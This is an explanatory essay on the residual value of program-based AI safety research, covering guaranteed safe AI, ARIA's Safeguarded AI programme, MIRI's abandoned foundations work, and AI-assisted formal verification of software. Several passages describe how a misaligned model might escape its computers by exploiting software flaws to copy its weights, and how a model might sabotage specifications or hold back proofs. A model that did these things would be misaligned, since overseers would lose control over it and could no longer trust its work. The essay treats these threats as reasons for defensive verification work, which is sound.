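# What program-based AI safety research is worth if end-to-end neural networks win

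## What is the bet on program-based AI, and what counts as losing it?

Program-based AI safety research tries to make AI safe by building systems that hold their knowledge and decisions in explicit code or formal models, which people and software tools can read. An end-to-end neural network instead maps inputs to outputs through numerical weights set by training, with no readable program in between. The models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. Some safety researchers have bet time and money on program-based systems, hoping these could do enough of the work people want from AI and that their readability would let researchers prove them safe. If neural networks win, the research may still have uses, but how many depends on what the networks replace.

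### One task, done both ways

A thermostat is about the smallest example. Suppose a heater should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees Celsius. As a program, the policy takes three lines:

- If the temperature is below 19, switch the heater on.
- If the temperature is above 21, switch the heater off.
- Otherwise leave the heater as it is.

Anyone can read these lines and predict what the heater will do at any temperature.

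To get a neural network to do the same job, an engineer collects examples of temperatures and correct settings, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. A single artificial neuron is enough here. It computes a score from the temperature *T* and the heater's present state *s* (1 for on, 0 for off), and the heater runs whenever the score is positive. Training might end with this:

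score = 15.64 − 0.83*T* + 1.71*s*

Neither 19 nor 21 appears in the network, but a little algebra shows what it does. If the heater is off, the network turns it on below about 18.84 degrees. If the heater is on, the network keeps it on up to about 20.90. This is close to the program's rule but not identical. At 18.9 degrees with the heater off, the program turns the heater on and the network does not.

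With three weights the algebra takes a minute, but large language models have billions, and nobody can work back from them to a rule in this way. For very small networks, researchers have automated the process. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on simple algorithmic tasks. Their method, MIPS, converted each network into a finite state machine (a list of states and the rules for moving between them) and then into Python code. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, did not. GPT-4 solved 30. A network and a readable program can therefore express the same algorithm, at least when the algorithm is tiny.

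### Specifications, proofs and certificates

A specification states precisely what a system must do, in a formal language. A specification for the thermostat might require the heater to be on whenever the temperature is below 18 and off whenever it is above 22. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers. For the three-line program, the proof has two steps. Any temperature below 18 is also below 19, so the first line switches the heater on. Any temperature above 22 is also above 21, so the second line switches it off. These two steps cover every temperature in the specification, whereas a tester could try a thousand temperatures and miss the one that fails.

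The single neuron also happens to pass, because below 18 degrees its score is always above 0.70, and above 22 degrees it is always under −0.91. The proof was easy because there were only three numbers to reason about.

Proofs about real software can run to many thousands of steps, so people check them with a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing computer-checkable proofs, each contain one. People who rely on the proof therefore don't have to trust the person or program that found it.

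Such a proof is one kind of certificate, which is evidence that accompanies an output and takes far less work to check than the output would take to find. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British government funding agency ARIA, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example outside logic. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, rather like a store of energy. If the number keeps falling by at least some minimum amount while the system is outside the desired region, the system must eventually reach that region. For the thermostat, the number can be the distance between the room's temperature and the band from 19 to 21 degrees. If the heater warms the room by at least 0.1 degrees a minute, and the room cools by at least 0.05 degrees a minute with the heater off, the program's first two lines make this distance shrink whenever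 the temperature is outside the band. A room at 15 degrees then reaches 19 within 40 minutes.

A person can find that function without a computer. When a neural network controls a power grid, writing one by hand may be hopeless. Ammann describes a newer practice in which engineers train a second network to produce the certificate function and then check the result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The thermostat's certificate rests on an assumption about the room. Assumptions of this sort are central to the best-known form of the bet, "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in May 2024. The name covers a family of approaches with three parts in common:

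- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. In the thermostat example it consists of the two rates at which the room warms and cools.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model.

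The aim is a quantitative guarantee. For most systems that affect the physical world, nobody can prove that harm will never happen, so the specification may limit its probability instead. Ammann's example is an upper bound on how much the system may raise the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. A grid controller might meet the specification if its actions add no more than one in a million to the yearly chance of a blackout.

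The scheme attracts people because its argument for safety doesn't depend on the AI behaving well or on trusting its developer. A proof covers every situation that the world model describes, not just those the developer tested, and a sceptical outsider can rerun the checker. The component that proposes actions can still be a neural network, provided that the world model, the specification and the proof are explicit. Some researchers also hope to turn powerful networks themselves into code that a verifier can handle, as MIPS did on its small tasks.

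### The two gaps

A system can go wrong because its code doesn't match its specification. If the programmer had typed 91 instead of 19 in the first line, the heater would run at 25 degrees, and the attempted proof would fail at that line. A finished proof shows that the code matches the specification for every input the proof covers.

A proof does not close the specification gap, the difference between what the specification says and what people want or what the world does. If someone opens a window in January, the heater may no longer warm the room by 0.1 degrees a minute, as the specification assumes, and the room can stay cold even though the proof is still valid. The sensor might hang above a lamp and report 23 degrees when the room is at 15. The owner might be away for a month and prefer a low bill, but the specification doesn't include that preference. Attackers can also exploit the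 gap. A proof about a program's outputs may not cover its running time or power use, and either can leak a secret.

As proofs grow in scale, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then read with care. Some of the tools that ARIA's programme funds are meant to expose hidden assumptions and awkward cases. The programme also addresses the political question of whose view of acceptable risk a specification should express. Ammann warns that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in front of them. Researchers disagree over how far better models of the physical world could narrow the specification gap, and some treat proof as one layer of defence among several.

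### Two ways to lose

Suppose neural networks outperform program-based systems at the tasks people care about, and developers deploy the networks. This could be true in two rather different worlds.

In the weak defeat, neural networks do the reasoning but still produce programs, proofs and plans that people and tools can inspect. A language model writes the three-line thermostat program, an engineer reads it, and a proof checker confirms that it meets the specification. The heater then runs on the program and does not depend on the model, which remains opaque.

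In the strong defeat, the networks act directly: the network takes the sensor reading and switches the heater itself. An investigator may later have a log of the temperatures and when the heater switched, but no statement of the policy the network followed.

A single system can belong to both worlds. A coding agent, a model that carries out a long software task on its own, produces a program, which is the weak case. But it also runs commands while it works, and if one of them deletes a database, reading the finished program won't restore the data.

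The present looks mostly like the weak defeat. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that the company's engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. By January, Boris Cherny, the head of its coding tool Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Google's share of AI-generated new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), and human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent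 of its new code is now written by AI*. Claude also leads a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models, by the company's account in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Much of what these models produce is source code, which program-based research has methods for handling.

People may not read the code that neural networks write. On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not disclose how much of this code goes into production without human changes. Across the industry, according to Ammann, AI agents write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the means of verifying it lag behind. In one test Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit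 on its own, a job that would take a human engineer perhaps 2 to 17 weeks. Code that nobody inspects offers little more protection than a network that acts directly. Automatic checking could preserve the difference between losing to networks that write code and losing to networks that act directly.

### What the networks replace

The research has produced generators, languages and checkers, and a neural victory treats them very differently.

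Generators are search and synthesis engines that look for a program, proof or plan to fit a specification or a set of examples. An older engine might find the thermostat program by trying conditions and thresholds until a combination worked. MIPS, also a generator, was still competitive with GPT-4 on small tasks in early 2024. Generators are the part that neural networks replace if they win, because there is little reason to maintain a slower engine once a language model can write the program or find the proof.

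Neural networks change the work on languages for writing models and specifications, but they don't remove the need for these languages, because somebody still has to state what the system must do. A network can draft that statement, but a person who can't read the draft can't tell whether it is the right one. Engineers already have many such languages, including differential equations, Markov processes (which describe systems that change at random from step to step) and Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run side by side). Real systems often need several of them at once. A power station, for example, combines digital switches with continuous physics and chance. ARIA's programme is therefore looking for a common foundation for all of these languages. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of data, which Codd published in 1970 and which became the basis for the database language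 SQL, except that the heaviest users would now be AI agents.

Checkers decide whether a proof or other certificate is valid. They are valuable because they are small and independent of whatever produced the certificate. If a large neural network did the checking, the user would again have to trust weights that nobody can read. Ammann wants to leave the hard work of searching to AI "while the checker stays small and trusted". In line with this, ARIA has moved £18 million that it had earmarked for fine-tuning machine-learning models into tools for modelling and verification.

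The strong defeat would reduce the value of languages and checkers as well as generators. If networks emitted no programs or proofs, languages and checkers would have much less to work on, though engineers could still apply them to a network's actions and to the ordinary software around it.

The residual value of the research, meaning its value if neural networks dominate, could come from four sources. The first is verified infrastructure, which includes operating systems, communication protocols and other software proven to be free of whole classes of flaws that people or AI systems could otherwise exploit. The second is checkable outputs, because a proof checker can accept or reject the work of an untrusted model. Third, formal tools could help people oversee AI agents, mainly through runtime monitors, which are separate programs that watch a system in use and block or replace actions that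 break stated rules. Fourth, program-based AI might serve as a fallback design if neural networks turned out to be too dangerous to rely on. Checkable outputs are useful only if the defeat is weak, while infrastructure and monitors would keep some of their use in a strong defeat. The fallback may require reviving the generators, because a design without neural networks has to find its programs some other way.

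## What did earlier bets of this kind leave behind?

Two research programmes offer some evidence about what such bets leave behind, because each changed its plans as neural networks advanced. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to prove that AI systems running things like power grids would behave safely. In 2025 ARIA cancelled a large part of that plan and moved the money to tools for checking what AI produces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, began looking in 2017 for a foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than deep learning. It gave up in 2020, having kept most of the work private.

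### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, directed Safeguarded AI at its launch. In the programme's original thesis (2024), Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Suppose a company wants a neural network to balance an electricity grid. The gatekeeper workflow would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for three jobs:

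- One adapted model would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout.
- Another would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and would produce a certificate for a proof checker.
- A training procedure would turn a third into a controller that is easy to verify.

The plan therefore included neural networks from the start, but the controller would act only within the limits set by the explicit parts.

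Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at a common objection. "Scaffolding" covered the modelling languages, the software platform and the proof checker, and was meant to address the objection that nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world. "Machine learning" would adapt frontier models, because critics thought a provably safe system could never compete economically. "Applications" would deploy a safeguarded system in a real organisation, because sceptics expected the economy to adopt mainstream AI instead.

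The programme's budget was £59 million when ARIA opened its first call in 2024, and ARIA still reported that total in December 2026. About 30% of it, £18 million, was for the machine-learning area, as a single grant to a non-profit. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from 2025, lists £14.2 million for the platform and its user interfaces. ARIA set aside £5.4 million for the first phase of applications.

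Dalrymple also had a political goal. If scientists agreed that the gatekeeper approach was feasible, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. The thesis includes a simple game-theoretic model of that choice. The outcome depends on how many years of research the approach needs and how much of the profit from unconstrained AI it can earn along the way. Dalrymple estimated that the perceived figures at the time were 30 years and 3%, which give the players no reason to cooperate. A successful programme would shift the perceived figures to 13 years and 6%, making the choice a "stag hunt", a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too.

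### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the machine-learning area. It then opened the competition for the £18 million grant to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but never awarded it.

Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were consistent with this. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it would have developed were likely to "come online soon by default". Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

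The decision rested on a forecast. Dalrymple cited a general trend, but the chart published with the interview measured software research and development. A model that writes good code may still be poor at modelling a power grid. Training a controller to be easy to verify is another separate task, and the companies that build frontier models may have little reason to work on it. The forecast has held up well, at least for code. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI systems already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings.

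ARIA next changed the applications area. It had chosen nine teams for the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A second phase was planned for energy, supply chains and other areas where software controls physical processes, but ARIA cancelled it and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep dangerous models with both peaceful and harmful uses out of public hands, but ARIA concluded that AI progress had ruled this out.

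A gatekeeper is a weak defence against misuse because it can restrain only the models that people choose to run behind it. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, an attacker can leave the gatekeeper out, and defenders have to strengthen the systems under attack. A gatekeeper could still help an honest grid operator, and some version of it might serve as a backup if neural networks proved too dangerous.

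The programme also dropped its political goal. Ammann concedes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The original plan needed rival governments and companies to accept limits on their most powerful systems, whereas a water company can install a verified firewall without anyone else's agreement.

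### What ARIA dropped, kept and added

The table sorts the changes using the distinction between generators, languages and checkers, with a fourth row for the uses ARIA had in mind.

| | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | The £18 million grant for adapting frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers | None | None of ARIA's own |
| Languages | None | 22 theory projects; interfaces for writing and reviewing specifications | Wider scope, including software, hardware and systems of many agents |
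| Checkers | None | The proof language and its checker | Plans for many AI agents to check proofs in parallel |
| Uses | The second phase of projects in energy, supply chains and similar fields; consensus on gatekeepers | Nine first-phase projects, until they finish | Eight cybersecurity projects |

Most of the technical work ARIA dropped was on generators, as one would expect if neural networks win. But those generators were themselves neural networks, adapted for special tasks, so the case is evidence that general-purpose models make specialised ones less worth funding. We can't infer from it how an older, purely symbolic search engine would have fared.

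The work on languages survived intact. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that are together meant to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Dalrymple originally wanted these languages mainly for systems that control physical processes. ARIA now also wants them to cover software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge.

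Ammann describes a database for proof checking that treats storing a theorem and checking its proof as the same operation. An AI agent could add a theorem only by supplying a valid proof, so other agents could build on it without checking it again. Each agent would work on its own copy, and many could explore different proofs at once. Existing proof software is poorly suited to this because it was designed for human users.

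Some of the cancelled application work may also remain useful. According to ARIA, one of the first-phase teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. A future AI system could use those models, regardless of who builds the system, if somebody keeps the models up to date.

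The largest addition is in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams must produce software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more teams, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Applicants bring their own generators, and in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay presenting the scheme, ARIA tells them to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

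The toolkit may in turn improve the generators. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on its verification tasks, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. The training would also make the models more capable, which people who worry about the pace of AI may see as a drawback.

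### New leaders and open questions

ARIA's leadership changed during the redirection. Kathleen Fisher became chief executive in February 2026. She had earlier led HACMS, an American military research programme that used formal verification to protect software from attack. Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann that spring, after almost three years, and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve for three years, so the handover is not in itself a sign of trouble. ARIA listed Ammann as programme director in mid-October 2026, but by 23 November the programme's team list did not include Ammann and gave no reason.

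The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann says it is still unclear how quickly AI-assisted verification can move from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether this will justify another funding call in 2027. Someone will have to maintain the open-source tools, document them and agree on standards after ARIA's funding ends.

The hardest question is whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", because a programme that has given up its own generators has to rely on someone else's. A proof checker lets people use a proof from a model they don't trust, but the programme would still need steerable models to help write the specifications. If an engineer asks for a thermostat that always heats the room below 18 degrees, a misbehaving model could write 8 instead of 18, and the proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement. A model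 might also decline to look for a proof, or conceal a better one. Human review can catch some of this, though it gets harder as the specifications grow.

### MIRI's private research line

MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its errors. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative. Gradient descent works on a wide range of problems, but it produces systems that nobody designed and few people can understand. MIRI hoped to find an equally general method whose results would be transparent from the start.

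This was a bet on a new kind of generator. Soares, who ran MIRI, did not expect it to match deep learning for speed or convenience, and admitted that the algorithms would not classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI's researchers looked for parts of thinking they could make transparent, and did not want to return to the hand-written rules of early AI. They built software to test their ideas about alignment, wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and drew on type theory, which also underlies proof systems such as Lean and Rocq.

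MIRI was optimistic. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported that it had recently added three research staff, including the Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Soares wrote, "None of us expect this research to die soon."

Outsiders had little information because MIRI had decided to keep most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares thought half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, and had noticed that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publication. Publishing insights about alignment also risked helping people build more powerful AI.

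Soares illustrated the danger with two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces a single approximate number with a lower and an upper bound. A calculator might give the square root of 2 as 1.414, while interval arithmetic would give the range 1.414 to 1.415. The range shows how large the error can be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should share them widely. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning. Discoveries of that sort could speed up dangerous AI, and Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which sort MIRI would make.

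Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and thought MIRI would probably face most of these difficulties in full. Two years later, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of its originators, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Part of the problem was that progress looked too slow given how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new projects.

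Nobody outside MIRI can say what this line of research cost. It spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, but that total included MIRI's other research and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

This line of research left little that others could reuse. Soares mentioned one by-product, a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem of how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. A paper was due "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but it was not among the publications that MIRI highlighted in 2020.

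MIRI's published work from those years came from other projects running at the same time. MIRI named two of them as the most interesting of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. This problem is familiar in guaranteed safe AI, where the world model behind a proof is never completely accurate. Kosoy now leads "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", one of the 22 theory projects that ARIA funds. How much the project draws on infra-Bayesianism is unclear from its title, but the theory is published and others can build on it.

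### Why one left more than the other

Two cases are too few to show which features make a programme useful after a defeat. Safeguarded AI and MIRI's line differed in almost every way, including funding, management and the difficulty of their goals. If MIRI's theory was wrong, publishing it might have left others with little more than a warning. Safeguarded AI is also unfinished, so mostly its funding and plans have survived so far, and it is too early to know whether the tools will work. The main accounts of both cases come from the people who made the decisions. The comparison can still suggest how research keeps or loses its value.

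Earlier bets left more behind when their work was open. Work in ARIA's tooling area is open-source or permissively licensed by default, so other researchers could continue it if the programme ended. Part of the original plan was less open. Dalrymple wanted a single secure British institution to do the machine-learning research, and expected much of it to stay private. ARIA cancelled that area before awarding the main grant. If it had spent the £18 million first and stopped two years later, outsiders might have inherited as little as they did from MIRI.

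The programmes also had opposite relationships to deep learning. Safeguarded AI relies on neural networks to do the laborious parts of formal verification, so better models should make its tools easier to use. MIRI needed to finish before deep learning produced very powerful AI, so rapid progress in deep learning left it less time. This helps explain why Dalrymple could treat faster progress as a reason to expand the toolkit, while Soares gave MIRI's slow pace as a reason to stop.

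MIRI had considered what its work would be worth if neural networks won. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, most of the potential impact would come from applying the ideas directly to deep-learning systems. Secrecy would then matter less, because the ideas would have little time to influence how people built AI. But MIRI could not be sure that time was short, so it chose a policy that would also be safe if it wasn't. The choice was reasonable given that uncertainty, but it meant that people working on neural networks never got the chance to try the ideas.

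Even if MIRI had published everything, its main product would have been hard to combine with neural networks. It was a new foundation for optimisation, an alternative to gradient descent, so a developer who had already trained a large model would have had to start again to use it. ARIA's tools can work alongside neural networks. A proof checker can check proofs that a neural network produces, and the modelling languages can describe a neural controller as one component of a larger system. The cybersecurity projects should help to show whether the tools are good enough for software that people depend on, because ARIA has arranged for a separate team to attack what those projects build.

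## Is verified software worth more when neural networks write and attack code?

ARIA turned to cybersecurity because it expected attackers to get hold of powerful AI models. Verified software should withstand attacks from those models better than software that has only been tested. The case is strongest for coding errors that let an attacker take over a machine, and AI has made proofs against such errors much cheaper to produce. But some verified software has failed in places that no proof covered.

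### Why better attackers make proofs more valuable

AI models have improved quickly at attacking software. Anthropic asked two of its models to write exploits for flaws in the web browser Firefox. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to take control of a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a more capable model, produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts.

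Defenders can use the same models to find bugs and fix them first, so better AI doesn't automatically favour attackers. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable bugs. Defenders find and fix each one with probability *p*, attackers find each bug that remains with probability *q*, and all of these chances are independent. The chance that the attackers end up with at least one bug is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))²⁰

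If defenders find 90% of the bugs and attackers find 10% of the rest, the chance is about 18%. If attackers improve until they find 90% of the rest, it rises to about 85%. If defenders then improve until they find 99% of the bugs, it falls back to about 17%. Defenders have to fix nearly every bug in every program they rely on just to return to where they started. A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind reduces the chance to zero for that kind, however good attackers become.

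Neural networks also write much of the code that needs protecting, and engineers can't read it all. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and argues that developers would verify far more software if proofs took little effort.

Hardened software could limit two kinds of harm. People who misuse a model to attack a hospital or a water company would find fewer flaws to exploit. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would have fewer ways out of the computers it runs on. To copy its weights to an outside server, such a model would have to use permissions it already has, get a person to help, or exploit a flaw in the software around it. Verified software closes off only the last route. But nobody has to understand the model for this to work, so verified software would still be useful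 if networks acted directly and left no program to inspect.

### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

The idea is older than large language models. Kathleen Fisher's HACMS programme began in 2012 at DARPA, the American military's research agency, to protect vehicles from hackers. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

The engineers divided the helicopter's mission computer into compartments and used seL4, a small verified kernel, to keep them apart. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware for every other program, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 lets a program use only the memory and devices for which it has explicit permission. The camera software could therefore stay unverified, because a hacker who took it over would have no access to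 the flight controls.

Before the rebuild, a red team of friendly hackers could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily. In 2015 they had six weeks to attack the new system, and the engineers let them start inside the compartment that ran the camera, but they failed to break out. This was a single team using the tools of 2015, so we can't infer how the design would fare against a model like Mythos Preview. But containing an AI is the same kind of problem, because the attacker starts inside and the kernel has to keep it there.

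In 2009, an Australian team finished a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what an abstract specification allows. The team found 144 bugs during the proof, after ordinary testing had found 16. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the project took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of C. Almost half of the effort went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Even so, at the same effort per line, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years, which few organisations could fund.

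Language models reduced the work needed to verify software in stages. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an expert at the formal-methods company Galois, describes an early version of Claude Code that could complete many complex proof steps on its own. It still needed the expert as a "project manager" to guide it through the whole job.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They argue in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the work is needed because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. Writing a specification for each library would have been slow, so they reused existing tests.

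The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on many random or mutated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Developers write a short test program, or entry point, that passes the fuzzer's data to the part of the software they want to test. Years of fuzzing have not removed all the bugs. When Anthropic ran two of its earlier models once on each of roughly 7,000 such entry points, each model caused a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases.

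A fuzzer checks that the program doesn't crash on the inputs it happens to try. To turn the test into a theorem, one replaces those inputs with all inputs up to a size limit:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, running the compiled program on that input ends in a normal exit.*

A normal exit rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code) and memory-safety errors, such as writing outside a reserved block of memory. Claude writes a proof of the theorem, and Rocq checks it.

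A failed proof can expose a bug. Suppose a library reads messages that begin with their own length, *n*, which it stores as a 32-bit number. The library reserves *n* + 1 bytes of memory and copies the message into them. To prove that this is safe, Claude has to show that every byte lands inside the reserved block. The proof fails when *n* is 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number. This is because *n* + 1 then wraps round to 0, so the library reserves nothing and the copy overwrites other data. For every smaller *n* the proof is easy, because *n* bytes fit into *n* + 1.

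The theorem is false in this case, so no proof can succeed, but an engineer can see from where the proof got stuck which input causes the problem. A fuzzer that picked lengths at random would hit that input about once in four billion tries. Real fuzzers deliberately try extreme values and would probably find this bug, but they can miss one that requires an unusual combination of values. Once a programmer adds a line that rejects lengths above 64 MB, the proof succeeds.

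The finished proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

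Developers can find bugs this way without finishing a proof. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had a model formalise the code of the company's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but note that such a run doesn't show the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, and think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specifications and models.

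A no-crash theorem is a weak specification, because a decompression library that returned the wrong data without crashing would still satisfy it. Anthropic and Theorem therefore tried stronger ones. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. In a test on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the interpreter and CPython gave the same results in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 programs where they differed were all known edge cases.

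The largest limitation is that few people run the programs the proofs cover. These programs are compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and combined with musl, a compact version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", usually with a larger C library called glibc. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries that load while a program runs, or faulty hardware. A bug in libexpat's source code probably affects every version, so the fixes also help people with ordinary computers. But the guarantee does not carry over to those computers, because a compiler for a different processor produces different instructions.

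The security companies Zellic and V12 began extending the approach to x86 in September 2026. By the end of October they had published a proof that follows a Linux program compiled with glibc from start to finish. Comparing two pieces of text in glibc takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the processor they chose, whereas the RISC-V version in musl takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps. The theorem assumes that processor, and it does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up. Leip describes the release as a research preview.

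### A proof about Signal

Crashes are only one way for a secure messenger to fail. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs that the code behind Signal, a private messaging app, protects its users' messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy* means that an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two phones agree on at the start of a conversation.
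- *Authentication* means that each phone is really talking to the other and not to an impostor.
- *Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read old messages.
- *Post-compromise security* means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker has stolen its keys.

Cryptographers had long proved such properties about protocols on paper. But a programmer can implement a sound protocol badly, and before DeepMind's system, nobody had connected such proofs to the unmodified code of a widely used product. One AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. A formal model described how ARM processors, the kind in most phones, execute each instruction. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

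The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts had to review only about 1% of the code base.

A specification can be so weak that insecure code satisfies it, so DeepMind tested its own. The researchers reintroduced two bugs in a copy of the code that Signal had already fixed, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification can rule out insecure code, but two known bugs can't show that it would catch every important one.

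The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also don't cover the rest of the phone, so a thief with an unlocked phone or an attacker who has taken over its operating system can still read the messages on it.

### Verified kernels

If the aim is to contain a misaligned model, verifying the kernel matters more than verifying a messaging app. AI agents have now verified xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching and that is about the size of seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the bytes of the compiled kernel and the user programs that run on it. The proof also covers memory shared by several processor cores, which introduces a kind of error that proofs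 about single-threaded code leave out.

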